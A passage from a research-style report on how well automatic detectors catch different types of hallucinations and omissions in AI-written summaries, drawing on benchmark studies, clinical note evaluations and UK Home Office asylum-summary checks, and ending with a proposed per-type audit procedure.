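| Out-of-article error (unsupported addition) | It was the first library to lend books online | 212 | 42.5% | 64.6% | 59.9% |
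| Sentence error | It is a modern building with minimalist architecture | 103 | 29.1% | 85.4% | 77.7% |
| Entity error | The Jefferson *School* has rare books | 50 | 46.0% | 84.0% | 64.0% |
| Relation error | The library is *beside* a park (inside it) | 27 | 40.7% | 66.7% | 51.9% |

Here, the error type "sentence error" means that the whole sentence contradicts the source, so correcting one word wouldn't be enough. FineSurE caught 88 of the 103 sentence errors, and AlignScore caught only 30. AlignScore's false-alarm rate was about 15%, so it did only modestly better than random flagging on this type.

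Neither scheme has a separate type for numbers, dates or negations. UniSumEval counts a wrong number as an entity error. A missing "not" could be a relation error or a sentence error, depending on how much of the sentence it made false. In the inspection summary, "41 valves" would therefore count as the same type of error as a wrong company name, and FineSurE's 84% could combine very different results for the two.

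The error-type labels can also be odd. One summary of a story states that the medical staff knew about the danger of contagious disease from the beginning, but in the story someone warns them later. The annotators labelled this mistake about time as an entity error. All 11 detectors missed the error.

### False flags and faulty labels

On UniSumEval, the three detectors in the table each flagged between 904 and 1,179 sentences. Annotators had marked 75% to 83% of those sentences as correct. FineSurE flagged about 17% of correct sentences. If its false alarms were independent, a rule that rejects any summary with a flagged sentence would reject 97% of faultless 19-sentence summaries.

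Detectors were probably right to flag some sentences that annotators had labelled correct. Zhong and Litman examined the 200 DiverSumm sentences on which detectors most often disagreed with the human labels. At least nine of ten systems disagreed with the label on each sentence. Annotators had labelled 177 of the 200 as correct, but many of these were incomplete or ungrammatical. One ended "help people understand the implications of." Zhang, Xu and Perez-Beltrachini, who assembled DiverSumm, had already removed some examples whose sentence labels conflicted with the label for the whole summary.

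*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* tested this more directly on short news articles. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged summaries from two older collections, and two people reviewed up to 100 disagreements per collection. In 44 of the reviewed cases, both models flagged a hallucination in a summary that the original annotators had passed, and the reviewers agreed with the models in 43. But the reviewers saw the models' explanations before deciding and had co-written the study, so they may have been too ready to agree. When only one model disagreed with the original annotators, the reviewers sided with it less often. They agreed with Gemini in about three-quarters of such cases and with GPT-5 Mini in fewer than a third.

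Agreement falls further when annotators mark the exact words that are wrong. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two people marked 176 and 154 errors in the same set of longer summaries. The overlap between their marks had an F1 score of only 0.20 or 0.34, depending on how strictly the researchers matched them. GPT-4o's marks overlapped less with the first annotator's, at 0.09 and 0.19. Some of this kind of disagreement is about where an error begins and ends. Belikova and Rykov compared annotators' marks on another test set and found that in 22% of the pairs that differed, one person's marks lay inside the other's. The scoring rule therefore determines whether a detector that highlights only "41" gets credit for an error marked as "41 of 212 valves failed".

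### Older and newer writing models

Zhong and Litman also split UniSumEval by the model that wrote the summary. They used Pearson's correlation to measure how closely each detector's summary scores followed the share of sentences that people had marked correct. The correlation is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall together exactly and 0 when they have no linear relationship.

| Detector | BART and T5 | Open LLMs | Commercial LLMs |
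|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 0.40 | 0.30 | −0.04 |
| FineSurE | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.02 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.14 |

The open models were Phi-2, Mistral 7B, Mixtral and Llama 2, and the commercial ones were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2.1. Only Gemini's correlation was statistically distinguishable from zero for the commercial models' summaries.

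A detector can catch errors and still have a near-zero correlation with human scores if nearly all the summaries are faultless, because those scores then barely vary. *CHI* (2026) describes this ceiling effect in SummEval, a collection of news summaries in which 81.6% received the top mark for consistency. *CHI* therefore also averages each writing model's scores over 100 articles to show whether a detector ranks the models correctly. This helps someone choosing a summariser, but not a reader who needs to know whether a particular summary is wrong.

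Recall is more informative. The error counts below are consistent with the published percentages for each group of writers and add up to the published totals. The last two columns combine the results of three LLM-based detectors (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and MiniCheck-7B).

| Writing models | Unsupported additions | Sentence errors | Entity errors | Relation errors | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
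| BART and T5 | 82 | 60 | 30 | 8 | 62% | 9% |
| Open LLMs | 88 | 35 | 18 | 15 | 51% | 6% |
| Commercial LLMs | 42 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 13% | 3% |

On average, each of these detectors found about 7 of the 56 errors in the commercial models' summaries, and only 3 of the 42 unsupported additions. The low correlations therefore reflect missed errors as well as a ceiling effect. Older specialised detectors caught about 20 of the 56 errors but also flagged 32% of the correct sentences, so they did little better than guessing.

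The commercial models made fewer errors than BART and T5. If the nine models each wrote an equal share of the summaries, the commercial models made about 0.2 errors per summary and BART and T5 about 0.8. Unsupported additions rose from 46% of errors with BART and T5 to 75% with the commercial models, while entity errors fell from 17% to 4%. Grammatical errors make up 26% of the errors in DiverSumm, whose summaries come from BART and PEGASUS, but *HALoGEN* (2025) found that modern LLMs seldom make them. A detector's overall recall on DiverSumm therefore depends partly on how well it catches errors that current summarisers rarely make.

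*HALoGEN* seems to contradict UniSumEval on unsupported additions. Among its better models, 83% of hallucinations in summaries came from misreading the supplied text and 17% from bringing in an outside fact. Their definitions may explain much of the difference. UniSumEval's additions include opinions and interpretations that a reader can't verify in the source. In one summary, GPT-4 named isolation, adaptation and the ethics of colonisation and medical experiments as a story's themes, and the annotators marked the sentence as an out-of-article error. The sentence contains no outside fact, and many readers would accept it as a fair description, as most of the LLM judges did.

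Another human-labelled collection, *FaithBench* (2024), allows for such cases. According to *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), its annotators could label a hallucination "unwanted", "benign" if general knowledge supported it but the article didn't, or "questionable" if the classification was unclear. FaithBench contains ten LLMs' summaries of 75 articles, and detectors were only about 50% accurate on them. That figure is a poor guide to accuracy on ordinary summaries, because the researchers chose articles on which detectors often disagreed, and when two detectors disagree, one of them must be wrong.

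### Human-labelled tests with newer judges

No test in 2026 repeats the UniSumEval comparison with current writers and judges, but several smaller tests use newer models. On the human-labelled dialogue summaries in *DIAL-SUMMER*, GPT-5 did well at finding omitted conversation turns and distorted viewpoints, and fairly well at finding unsupported context and statements attributed to the wrong speaker. The judges struggled with changed meaning, and the researchers suspect this is because LLMs tolerate more change than the annotators, who applied a fairly strict standard. If so, some of the missed errors are disagreements about how much a summary may rephrase.

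Current judges also differ greatly. In *Reliability Gated Multi-Teacher Distillation for Low Resource Abstractive Summarization* (2026), GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked the same 1,000 summaries in a language with relatively little training data. GPT-5.2 found hallucinations in none of them, and Claude in 25.5%. Five annotators then reviewed 100 summaries on which the judges had disagreed, and supported Claude in 84% of cases and GPT-5.2 in 38%. These figures add up to more than 100%, so the annotators must have accepted both verdicts in some cases.

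Detectors can also rank differently across fields. *LLM-ReSum* (2026) compared 14 automatic measures on seven datasets, including government documents averaging 27,631 words. The trained version of SummaC agreed most closely with human ratings of consistency on news and scientific papers, but specialised measures like it did not reliably perform as well in other fields. The comparison doesn't separate types of error.

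### Labels in medicine, finance and law

*A Meta-Evaluation of Faithfulness Metrics for Long-Form Hospital-Course Summarization* (Adams, Zucker and Elhadad, 2023) is an early study with expert labels. The researchers trained the Longformer Encoder-Decoder, a model now long outdated, to summarise hospital stays. Six clinicians then checked 29 summaries of HIV patients' stays against 703 clinical notes. They judged each condition, drug, procedure or action rather than whole sentences, and a summary had 27 of these items on average.

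The clinicians found a mistake in 18% of these items. In 11% the details were incorrect, in 3% the summary left out important information about the item, and 4% did not appear in the notes. The clinicians considered 57% of the incorrect details critical, meaning they could harm the patient's present or future treatment, compared with 37% of the missing details. The "incorrect" class combines wrong doses, wrong dates, misreported symptoms and drugs linked to the wrong condition, so a detector's results on the class as a whole can't show which of these errors it catches.

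One error was an instruction copied exactly from an earlier note, "Rest - as per assessment", although the patient was gravely ill by the time of discharge. A source-based detector that looks for one supporting passage would find an exact match. Adams and colleagues also found that existing detectors relied too heavily on how much of a summary was copied. Most detectors matched the clinicians' labels best when given one summary sentence at a time and only the most relevant parts of the notes.

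More recent schemes divide errors into narrower types. *MedHal* (2025) describes a set of LLM-written patient summaries in which medical students marked eleven types of error, including unsupported medications and procedures. *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026) has a separate type for unsupported times, such as "next 6 weeks" when the record gives no duration. Annotators must choose the most specific type, and the medication type includes dosages, so a wrong dose counts as a medication error, not a wrong number. *CuraView* (2026) comes closest to the distinctions an audit would need, with separate types for times, values and negations. Its example of a negation error is "no history of diabetes" rewritten as "history of diabetes".

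In finance, *FRED* (2025) separates numerical from temporal errors, but its temporal type includes both wrong years and wrong order, and its relation type covers causes, comparisons and ownership. It uses these types to create artificial training data. Pawar and colleagues include a type for flipped negations, but GPT-4.1 assigned their labels. In law, the annotators of *Gavel* (2026) recorded which checklist items appeared in each of 40 long case summaries, which averaged 1,130 words. These records help to test a search for omissions, but they don't classify errors. None of these studies reports how many human-labelled wrong numbers, wrong dates and lost negations a detector catches in long summaries.

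Such results would need many labelled summaries. *CARE* (2026) used three medical datasets in which each annotator marked between 2 and 32 sentences as hallucinated. In a dataset of 228 sentences, one annotator marked 12 and another marked 6, and they agreed on only 4. Dividing even the 12 among ten error types would leave about one example of each.

### Where errors fall

Long summaries tend to contain more errors near the end. In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) had several models write summaries up to 30% as long as the source. They divided each summary into five equal parts, split the sentences into small facts and scored these with MiniCheck. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average score fell from 0.81 in the first part to 0.75 in the last. Scores for GPT-4o mini and two sizes of Gemma 3 fell similarly.

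People who checked Llama's summaries found a much steeper decline than MiniCheck's scores showed. Averaged over eight source lengths from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, 91% of the facts in the first fifth of a summary were correct, but only 70% in the last fifth. If each fifth had the same number of facts, the last would contain about 36% of the summary's errors. MiniCheck's scores and the share of correct facts are different measures, but the comparison suggests that MiniCheck understated the problem at the end.

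Yang and colleagues suggest that Llama's scores fall towards the end because it increasingly attends to its own text as it writes. They measured nearly three times as much attention to generated text at the last sentence as at earlier ones. They also tested whether the fall could occur because the least important content comes last, but the scores of human-written news summaries dipped in the middle and recovered. Qwen2.5 7B was an exception, with almost equal scores in the first and last parts (0.86 and 0.84). When they switched off its sliding-window attention, which limits how far back the model can attend, its scores also fell towards the end. All of these models are from 2024 or early 2025, so newer ones may behave differently. The hospital summaries of Adams and colleagues, written by a much older model, also had more errors in later sentences, though their topics changed towards the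 end too.

Faithfulness also varies with position in the source. In *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, Wan, Vig and colleagues (2025) had six models summarise sets of documents or the sections of one long paper. They matched each summary sentence to the document or section that MiniCheck scored as its best support, then averaged the scores by position. Summaries were often most faithful to the beginning of the source, or to both the beginning and the end, and least faithful to the middle. This result depends entirely on MiniCheck. If it matched a false sentence about a middle section to a similar passage elsewhere, the low score would count against the wrong position.

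A model that checks summaries can be affected by where information appears in its prompt, just like a model that writes them. Wan and colleagues combined eight human-labelled collections and moved the documents most relevant to each summary to the beginning, middle or end of GPT-4o's prompt. Balanced accuracy changed by up to 7.8 percentage points, although the order shouldn't affect the verdict. On average, accuracy changed most from its original level when the relevant documents were in the middle. Most of these collections have only 90 to 377 summaries, so some of the changes may be due to chance. Checking each document separately and keeping the highest score was almost as accurate as giving GPT-4o all the documents at once (63.3% compared with 64.1%), and it doesn't depend on the order.

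### Planted and natural errors compared

Tests with planted and natural errors give partly similar results on which types are hard to detect. In *LongNovel*, judges were much worse at detecting scrambled order and false causes than wrong numbers. On DiverSumm, FineSurE's recall was also lowest for the type that covers order and cause, at 26 of 35. The gap between types was smaller than in *LongNovel*, perhaps because the sources were much shorter than novels. AlignScore caught 32 of the 35, but its false-alarm rate was 40%, so this is weak evidence that order and cause errors are easy to detect.

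Slight shifts in meaning are hard to detect, whether the errors are planted or natural. In the study by Thorat and colleagues, the planted errors that every LLM missed were mainly unsupported details, wrong inferences and changes of emphasis or meaning. The natural errors that all of Zhong and Litman's detectors missed were similar. In one summary, the important words all fit the story, but the reason given for a crew's deaths is wrong. The summary says they "paid for their ship with their lives", while in the story they died because of their greed when they came across a derelict ship.

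Recall on unsupported additions varied widely. A trained detector caught 95% of the information that Nirujan and colleagues had added to bug reports, but LLM judges caught 7% of the additions in commercial models' summaries. The detectors, texts and training differed, and so did the kind of addition. A model told to plant an addition usually invents a definite event or fact, whereas the additions GPT-4 makes by accident tend to be interpretations that sound reasonable. Recall was 92% to 98% on the additions in DiverSumm, whose summaries came from much weaker models. How hard a type of error is to catch therefore depends on which model made it, and recall on additions planted by one model may not hold for those another model makes by accident.

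Planted errors can still be useful for training. *HalluPeer* (2026) trained a detector based on Qwen3-32B on errors planted in reviews of scientific papers, then tested it on 1,161 real reviews in which people had found 20 hallucinations. The detector caught all 20, with a false-alarm rate of 22.1%. If each hallucination was in a different review and the rate applies to whole reviews, the detector also flagged about 250 reviews without hallucinations, so about 7% of the reviews it flagged contained one. With only 20 hallucinations in the test, the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from 84% to 100%.

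## Checks of AI summaries in health care, government and other sectors

Hospitals, companies and government departments also check AI summaries, usually by having experts compare a sample with the source documents and count the errors. These checks cover documents that people rely on at work, such as clinical notes and interview records. Most measure how often the summariser makes mistakes, but don't test how many of those mistakes an automatic detector would flag.

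### Notes of doctors' consultations

One of the largest clinical error counts is by Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. All the authors worked for Tortus AI, whose product writes clinical notes, and the prompts they tested included the company's own. They ran 18 experiments, each using GPT-4, a 2023 model, to write notes from 25 transcripts, mostly of mock primary care consultations. Two doctors compared each note with its transcript, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements.

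The doctors counted hallucinations by sentence in the note, and omissions by clinically relevant sentence in the transcript. An error was "major" if leaving it uncorrected could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment, and "minor" otherwise.

Of 12,999 note sentences, 191 (1.47%) contained hallucinations, of four types:

| Type | Meaning | Sentences | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Information that is not in the transcript | 82 | 43% |
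| Negation | The note negates a clinically relevant fact | 56 | 29% |
| Contextual | The note mixes unrelated topics | 33 | 17% |
| Causality | The note gives a cause that the transcript doesn't support | 20 | 10% |

Of these errors, 40% involve negations or causes. A check limited to names, numbers and dates would probably miss most of them. Most of the negation errors were in the note's plan section, which often contains instructions to colleagues or patients. The scheme has no separate type for wrong numbers or dates, so its results don't show how often GPT-4 got a dose or an appointment wrong.

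The doctors also found 1,712 omissions, or 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts. This figure is hard to compare with the 1.47%, which is a share of note sentences, so counting errors per note is clearer. The average note had 0.42 hallucinated sentences, 0.19 of them major, and 3.8 omissions, 0.64 of them major. Hallucinations were more likely to be major (44%, compared with 17% of omissions), but omissions were so much more common that they made up 77% of all major errors. A detector that checks only the claims in a note could therefore find at most 23% of the major errors.

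The 1.47% is an average over very different prompts, not the error rate of any one tool. In one experiment, GPT-4 first extracted a list of facts and then wrote the note from that list. The 25 notes had 54 hallucinations and 47 major omissions, compared with nine and 24 when it wrote directly from the transcript with a structured prompt. This is more evidence that intermediate steps can add errors. In another experiment, clinicians wrote the notes, and the total of 450 notes appears to include theirs. The clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations than GPT-4's but fewer omissions.

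With one of the two best prompts, GPT-4 made one major hallucination and ten major omissions in 25 notes, and with the other it made two major hallucinations and no major omissions in 25 notes. One prompt change made before these results was an instruction to include all important negations, such as "the patient has no fever". Asgari and colleagues describe a fall from four major hallucinations to one as a 75% reduction, but with only 25 notes per prompt, the difference could easily be due to chance.

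They then rated the risk of major errors with a method adapted from the rules for medical devices. The method combines the likelihood of an error, from very low (under 1%) to very high (over 90%), with its possible consequences, from a minor injury to several deaths.

The study did not test automatic flags, although it recommends LLM judges for a first screening. Its software did help the doctors by highlighting the transcript sentences that most closely matched the text under review. A doctor who read only the highlighted sentences could miss contrary evidence elsewhere in the transcript, as a detector can when it retrieves the wrong passage.

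### Emergency visits

In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo summarise the doctor's note from each of 100 randomly sampled adult visits to a San Francisco emergency department between 2012 and 2023. Two trainee emergency doctors checked each summary, with a senior doctor available to settle disagreements. The notes had a median length of about 800 words, so the study did not test summaries of long documents.

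The study uses "hallucination" only for invented content when the correct value isn't in the note, and "inaccuracy" for content that contradicts the note.

| Share of summaries with | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| At least one contradiction | 10% | 36% |
| At least one invention | 42% | 64% |
| At least one omission | 47% | 50% |
| No errors | 33% | 10% |

Both models are from 2023, so the rates are a poor guide to current tools. The reviewers' comments are more useful because they describe the errors. Of the 48 inventions they list for GPT-4, 15 filled gaps where the hospital had removed identifying details, a problem that wouldn't arise with complete records. Another 27 concerned what should happen after the visit, such as an appointment with a specialist or advice on when to return. These arrangements weren't in the note but often suited the patient's condition. Like the claim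 that the operator "notified the regulator", they are common in documents of their kind. Comparing token probabilities with and without the source might flag such additions, but Williams and colleagues didn't test any detector.

Several of the other errors involved negation, action or cause. One summary reported a positive result on a bedside examination when the result was negative, and another reported a CT scan as normal when it wasn't. A third stated the patient had received a painkiller that a doctor had ordered but nobody had given. Two summaries attributed symptoms to causes the notes didn't mention, such as "a cyst or surgery". The study groups errors by clinical topic, so it counts reversed test results under "examination findings" rather than separately.

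A senior doctor rated the potential harm of each GPT-4 error from 0 (none) to 7 (death). The mean was only 0.57, but three of the 122 errors scored 4 or more, meaning they could cause permanent harm. A low average for harm can hide the few errors that matter most, as an average detector score can. In the worst error, which scored 6, GPT-4 filled a removed passage with a diagnosis of vertigo, "likely due to a stroke", when the patient had a migraine. In the other two cases, one summary left out that staff had activated the hospital's stroke protocol, and the other left out a measurement of eye pressure.

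### Why published error rates differ so much

According to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of medical summaries, published hallucination rates range from 1.47% to 61.6%. Some of this range comes from what researchers count. The 1.47% that Asgari and colleagues found is a share of sentences, and their notes averaged 29 sentences. If hallucinations were independent, the share of notes with at least one would be

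1 − (1 − 0.0147)²⁹ = 35%

This 35% is close to the 42% that Williams and colleagues found for whole summaries with GPT-4, so the two rates that seem to differ by a factor of almost 30 may describe similar performance. The 35% would be lower if several hallucinations tended to occur in the same note.

The kind of document also matters. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* tested summaries of reports on a procedure that removes blood clots from the brain. Four models had hallucination rates of 23–25%. Of the hallucinations, 45% gave the wrong side of the body and another 31% named the wrong reopened vessel. One summary described a successful procedure as unsuccessful. The study suggests flagging statements in which the model has low confidence.

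### Hospital discharge summaries

*Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* compared physicians' and models' summaries of 100 hospital stays. Reviewers rated both kinds about equally in overall quality and had no preference between them, but the models' summaries were more likely to contain errors. The errors had low harm scores. A preference survey alone would not have shown the difference in accuracy.

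A newer pilot at Stanford gives more favourable results. TechTarget reports that 11 hospital doctors received nightly drafts for ten weeks from a system that used Gemini 2.5 Pro. Stanford (2026) describes the summaries as safe, with rare errors. The doctors' feedback mentioned some omissions and inaccuracies but few hallucinations, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Stanford Researchers Built AI-Enabled Tool for Hospital Discharge Summaries*. Such feedback can include only the errors that doctors notice, and they were free to ignore a draft altogether.

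Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* reports on a pilot with 100 hospital admissions. Trainee doctors edited a smaller share of the AI-written summaries than of the physician-written ones, but senior doctors who reviewed the notes found more inaccuracies in those that began as AI drafts. The researchers were concerned about automation bias, the tendency to trust polished machine output and overlook its mistakes. In this pilot, using the amount of editing to measure accuracy would have wrongly ranked the AI drafts as more accurate.

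### An automatic count in seven hospitals

An August 2026 preprint by Bodanki, Capone and colleagues did use a detector, to evaluate a summarising tool built into Epic, a widely used health record system, in a group of seven hospitals. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) gives the main figures. The researchers developed the detector on 30 summaries, compared its results with physicians' judgements on five more, and then ran it on another 671. The detector split those 671 summaries into 40,452 small facts and flagged 11.79% of them, about seven per summary.

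The detector flagged 11.79% of the facts, from which Yesil Science concludes that the tool had fabricated nearly one in eight. Some of the flags may be false alarms, and the detector may also have missed errors. In the five validation summaries, it disagreed with the physicians on nine of the 295 facts, an agreement rate of 96.95%.

A detector can have high agreement with physicians but low recall. If the physicians had found 12 errors among the 295 facts, and the detector had missed nine of them and raised no false alarms, agreement would still be 96.95%, but recall would be 25%.

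The flag rate of 11.79% allows a rough estimate of the detector's minimum recall. Suppose its verdicts were also wrong for 3.05% of the facts in the other 671 summaries. If all of these mistakes were false alarms, the true error rate would be 8.74%. If they were all missed errors, it would be 14.84%, and recall would be 11.79 / 14.84, or 79%. Recall would therefore be at least 79%, provided that five summaries are enough to represent the rest. Even then, the detector could miss every error of a type that made up a fifth of the total. Yesil Science gives no breakdown by error type, so these figures don't show whether the detector can catch a reversed test result.

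The tool also used an average of only 5.8% of the available patient notes. The summary can't include facts recorded only in the unused notes. Hospital notes repeat a lot of information, though, so the share of important facts missing from the summaries may be lower than 94%.

The researchers also compared 385 pairs of summaries, each pair generated by the tool from the same record. The two summaries had the same meaning in only 37.9% of the pairs. The rest don't necessarily contain errors, since two accurate summaries of a long record can include different facts.

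### Asylum interviews in the United Kingdom

The UK Home Office, the ministry that decides asylum claims, uses a tool that summarises interview transcripts, some of them longer than 50 pages. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, by the campaign organisation Open Rights Group, describes the tool as built on GPT-4o. All asylum caseworkers have had access to the tool since April 2026.

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers a 2024 pilot. Technical specialists reviewed every summary before a decision-maker could use it, and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. The evaluation doesn't separate hallucinations from omissions, list the types of error or rate their severity. It also reports a survey with 26 responses, in which 23% of users (about six people) were not fully confident in the summaries.

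The evaluation found no sign that the tool affected the quality of decisions, but specialists had already removed the faulty summaries. Summaries aren't filtered this way in ordinary use. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026) adds that the Home Office doesn't require caseworkers to check the tool's output against the original material.

Specialists now check a small sample after the fact. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, quotes the results from the department's reply to a freedom of information request. Of 203 summaries, 139 passed, 45 (22%) failed and 19 have no stated result. Summaries that failed or raised concerns went to a second review, where 30 of 56 failed. If the 56 included all 45 original failures, the second review did not confirm at least 15 of them. The failure rate would then be 22% by the first review and 15%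 by the second, which shows how much the result depends on the reviewer.

The Home Office's published evaluation predates these checks, so it can't confirm the figures. They are consistent with Open Rights Group's report that the live error rate was higher than in the pilot, but the two rates measure different things. The pilot removed summaries that were inaccurate or missing information. In the live checks, a summary fails if specialists consider it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or give it 2 or less for consistency. Some of the 45 may therefore be accurate but unhelpful.

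One of the marking form's five criteria is relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts. Illingworth points out that a low relevance score can't make a summary fail. A specialist could still reject a summary with serious omissions as not useful, but the rule doesn't require it. Omissions deserve more weight because they outnumbered hallucinations in both clinical studies and in the bug-report summaries that Nirujan and colleagues checked.

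According to Open Rights Group, specialists checked 0.3% of summaries between April and July. Illingworth notes that the Home Office hasn't disclosed how many summaries the tool produced, and estimates about 70,000 from the number of cases it handles. If the checked summaries were typical, between 10,000 and 16,000 of these would have failed. Over four months, caseworkers sent seven reports to the inbox for problems with the tool. On these assumptions, they reported fewer than one faulty summary in a thousand. The true share could differ, because the sample may not be typical and caseworkers may have corrected errors without reporting them. Still, complaints are clearly a very poor measure of the number of errors.

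The Home Office's main answer to concerns about errors is that people make the decisions. *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), a minister's written answer to Parliament, describes the tool as an aid that can't decide a claim. The department also told the magazine WIRED that it regularly monitors the tools' performance, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). Human decisions protect against a wrong summary only if the caseworker notices the error. The pilot made this harder than necessary because its summaries didn't show where in the transcript each statement came from.

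Decision-makers with a summary reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster, a saving of 32%, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. Illingworth argues that the summary saves time only to the extent that it replaces the transcript. But it might also help people read the transcript faster because they know what to look for. Timing alone can't distinguish between these explanations. Evaluators could do so by planting errors in some of the summaries and recording how many of these errors readers correct.

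Illingworth reports that the courts service, the prosecution service and the schools inspectorate also use summarising tools and have listed them on the government's register of algorithms, where the Home Office's tool does not yet appear.

### Checking a summary from memory

The Home Office designed its tool partly to help decision-makers return to a case they have seen before, and doctors often review a note after the consultation it describes. Both may check the summary against their memory instead of the transcript, which is a weak check if the summary can change what they remember.

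Psychologists have known for decades that misleading information can alter memory. Loftus and Palmer, for example, found that the wording of a question affected what witnesses remembered of an event. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024) applies the idea to chatbots. In its example, a person sees a crime involving a knife, an AI system asks about a gun that was never there, and the person later remembers a gun. The study is about witness interviews, not summaries. But if a false statement in a summary has a similar effect, an interviewer who reads that a claimant was arrested twice might remember two arrests, although the claimant mentioned only one.

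People may also be unaware that a summary has influenced them. Participants in *First Impressions* (2026) saw AI summaries alongside user reviews. They generally trusted the reviews more, and sided with them when the two conflicted. Yet the AI summary was the more influential source about twice as often as their rankings indicated, and it often influenced people who had marked it as unhelpful. Making people more sceptical may not be enough, since these participants were already sceptical.

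This weakens one of the Home Office's findings. Its evaluators interviewed 11 decision-makers to find out whether they relied too much on the summaries, and none felt that the summary had influenced their decisions. *First Impressions* concerns a different kind of choice, but it suggests that such answers can understate the summaries' influence. Staff who check summaries can reduce the risk by noting the key facts from the transcript before they read the summary.

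### Error rates and detection rates

These checks differ in what they counted and in whether they used automatic flags:

| Check | What reviewers or software counted | Results for negation or cause | Use of automatic flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | Hallucinated and omitted sentences | 56 negations, 20 causes | None |
| Williams and colleagues | Summaries with errors, grouped by clinical topic | Only individual examples | None |
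| Seven hospitals, as reported by Yesil Science | Facts that a detector flagged | None given | Checked against physicians on five summaries |
| Home Office pilot | Inaccurate or incomplete summaries | None given | None reported |
| Home Office live checks, as reported by Illingworth | Summaries that failed on usefulness or consistency | None given | None reported |

Recall measures the share of errors a detector catches, which can't be worked out from the summariser's error rate alone. Suppose two hospitals use the same tool and get the same mix of errors as Asgari and colleagues. One hospital's detector catches every fabrication and contextual error but no negation or causality errors, so its recall is 115 of 191 errors, or 60%. The other hospital's detector catches only the negation and causality errors, all 76 of them, so its recall is 40%. Before anyone corrects the notes, both hospitals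 have a hallucination rate of 1.47%, the same as they would have with no detector.

Knowing the mix of errors still helps a hospital see which types a detector needs to catch. But the hospital can't use tests on novels or news to estimate the detector's recall for each type.

The missing step would often add little work, because most of the effort goes into finding and labelling the errors. Asgari and colleagues could have run a detector on their 12,999 labelled sentences and counted how many of the 56 negations it flagged, along with its false alarms on the correct sentences. The recall estimates would have been rough. If the detector had caught 28 of the 56 negations, the 95% confidence interval would have run from 37% to 63%, and if it had caught 10 of the 20 causal errors, from 30% to 70%. But the test would still have shown whether the detector missed nearly all errors of either type,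 which can't be determined from the hallucination rate.

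## How a sector audit can measure coverage for each error type

Coverage is recall for one error type, measured on the summaries that an organisation produces. To measure it, auditors need a sample of those summaries, the detector's flags and experts who can check claims against the sources. The table divides the work into eight steps. Most of the steps are established practice in some field, but the procedure as a whole is a proposal, because none of the hospital and government checks described above combined them to report coverage by type.

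| Step | What the auditors do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List types | Adapt a published typology to the sector and define severity levels | Established in clinical studies |
| 2. Define the unit | Split summaries into claims and decide when a flag counts as catching an error | Splitting is established, but matching rules vary |
| 3. Sample summaries | Draw them at random from those in real use | Established |
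| 4. Run the detector | Use the version and threshold of daily work | Proposal |
| 5. Sample claims | Draw from both flagged and unflagged claims | Established in legal document review, a proposal for summaries |
| 6. Check claims | Have experts compare them with the source without seeing the flags | Expert checks are established, hiding the flags is mainly a legal practice |
| 7. Plant errors | Add examples of rare types | Established in research, a proposal for audits |
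| 8. Report | Give coverage and intervals by type, with false alarms | Proposal |

### Types, units and thresholds

A hospital might add error types for wrong doses and for the wrong side of the body, while an asylum office might add one for statements attributed to the wrong person. Each type needs a rule for borderline cases, such as whether a wrong date is also a wrong number. Auditors should fix these rules before they see any results, because merging two types afterwards can hide poor coverage of one of them. Two severity levels may be enough, such as the "major" and "minor" used by Asgari and colleagues.

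Whole sentences are often too large to use as the unit of an audit. In *LONGEVAL*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) split sentences at conjunctions and punctuation because those in their summaries held too much information to judge at once. For example, a summary might say "The operator notified the regulator of the leak on 3 May", losing a negation from the source and getting the date wrong. A detector that flags the whole sentence may have reacted only to the date. A strict rule gives credit for an error only when the flag marks or explains that error. For detectors that return only a score, auditors can calculate recall for each error type from units that contain a single error.

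Auditors should measure recall at the detector threshold in daily use. Recall can look much better at a threshold that would produce more flags than staff could review, which is why Pawar and colleagues reported it at fixed false-alarm rates. Auditors also need to record the versions of the summariser, its prompt and the detector, since a change to any of them can change coverage. The parties in the US case James v. Cerebras accepted a similar duty, according to eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026). They agreed to disclose the identity and version of each AI model they use to select documents, and to report any change to a prompt within three business days.

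### Scope and recall

A detector's scope is the part of a summary's content that it examines at all. If 60% of errors lie in names, numbers and dates, and a detector confined to those catches 70% of them, it covers 42% of all errors:

coverage of all errors = scope × recall within scope = 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42

This detector's developer could truthfully report a recall of 70%, and a buyer could easily mistake that for the share of all errors it catches. But the 70% applies only to errors in names, numbers and dates, which make up 60% of all errors, so the detector covers 42%. Even perfect recall on those errors would raise coverage to only 60%. Raising recall from 70% to 90% would bring coverage to 54%, as would adding a second check that catches 30% of the other errors (0.42 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.54).

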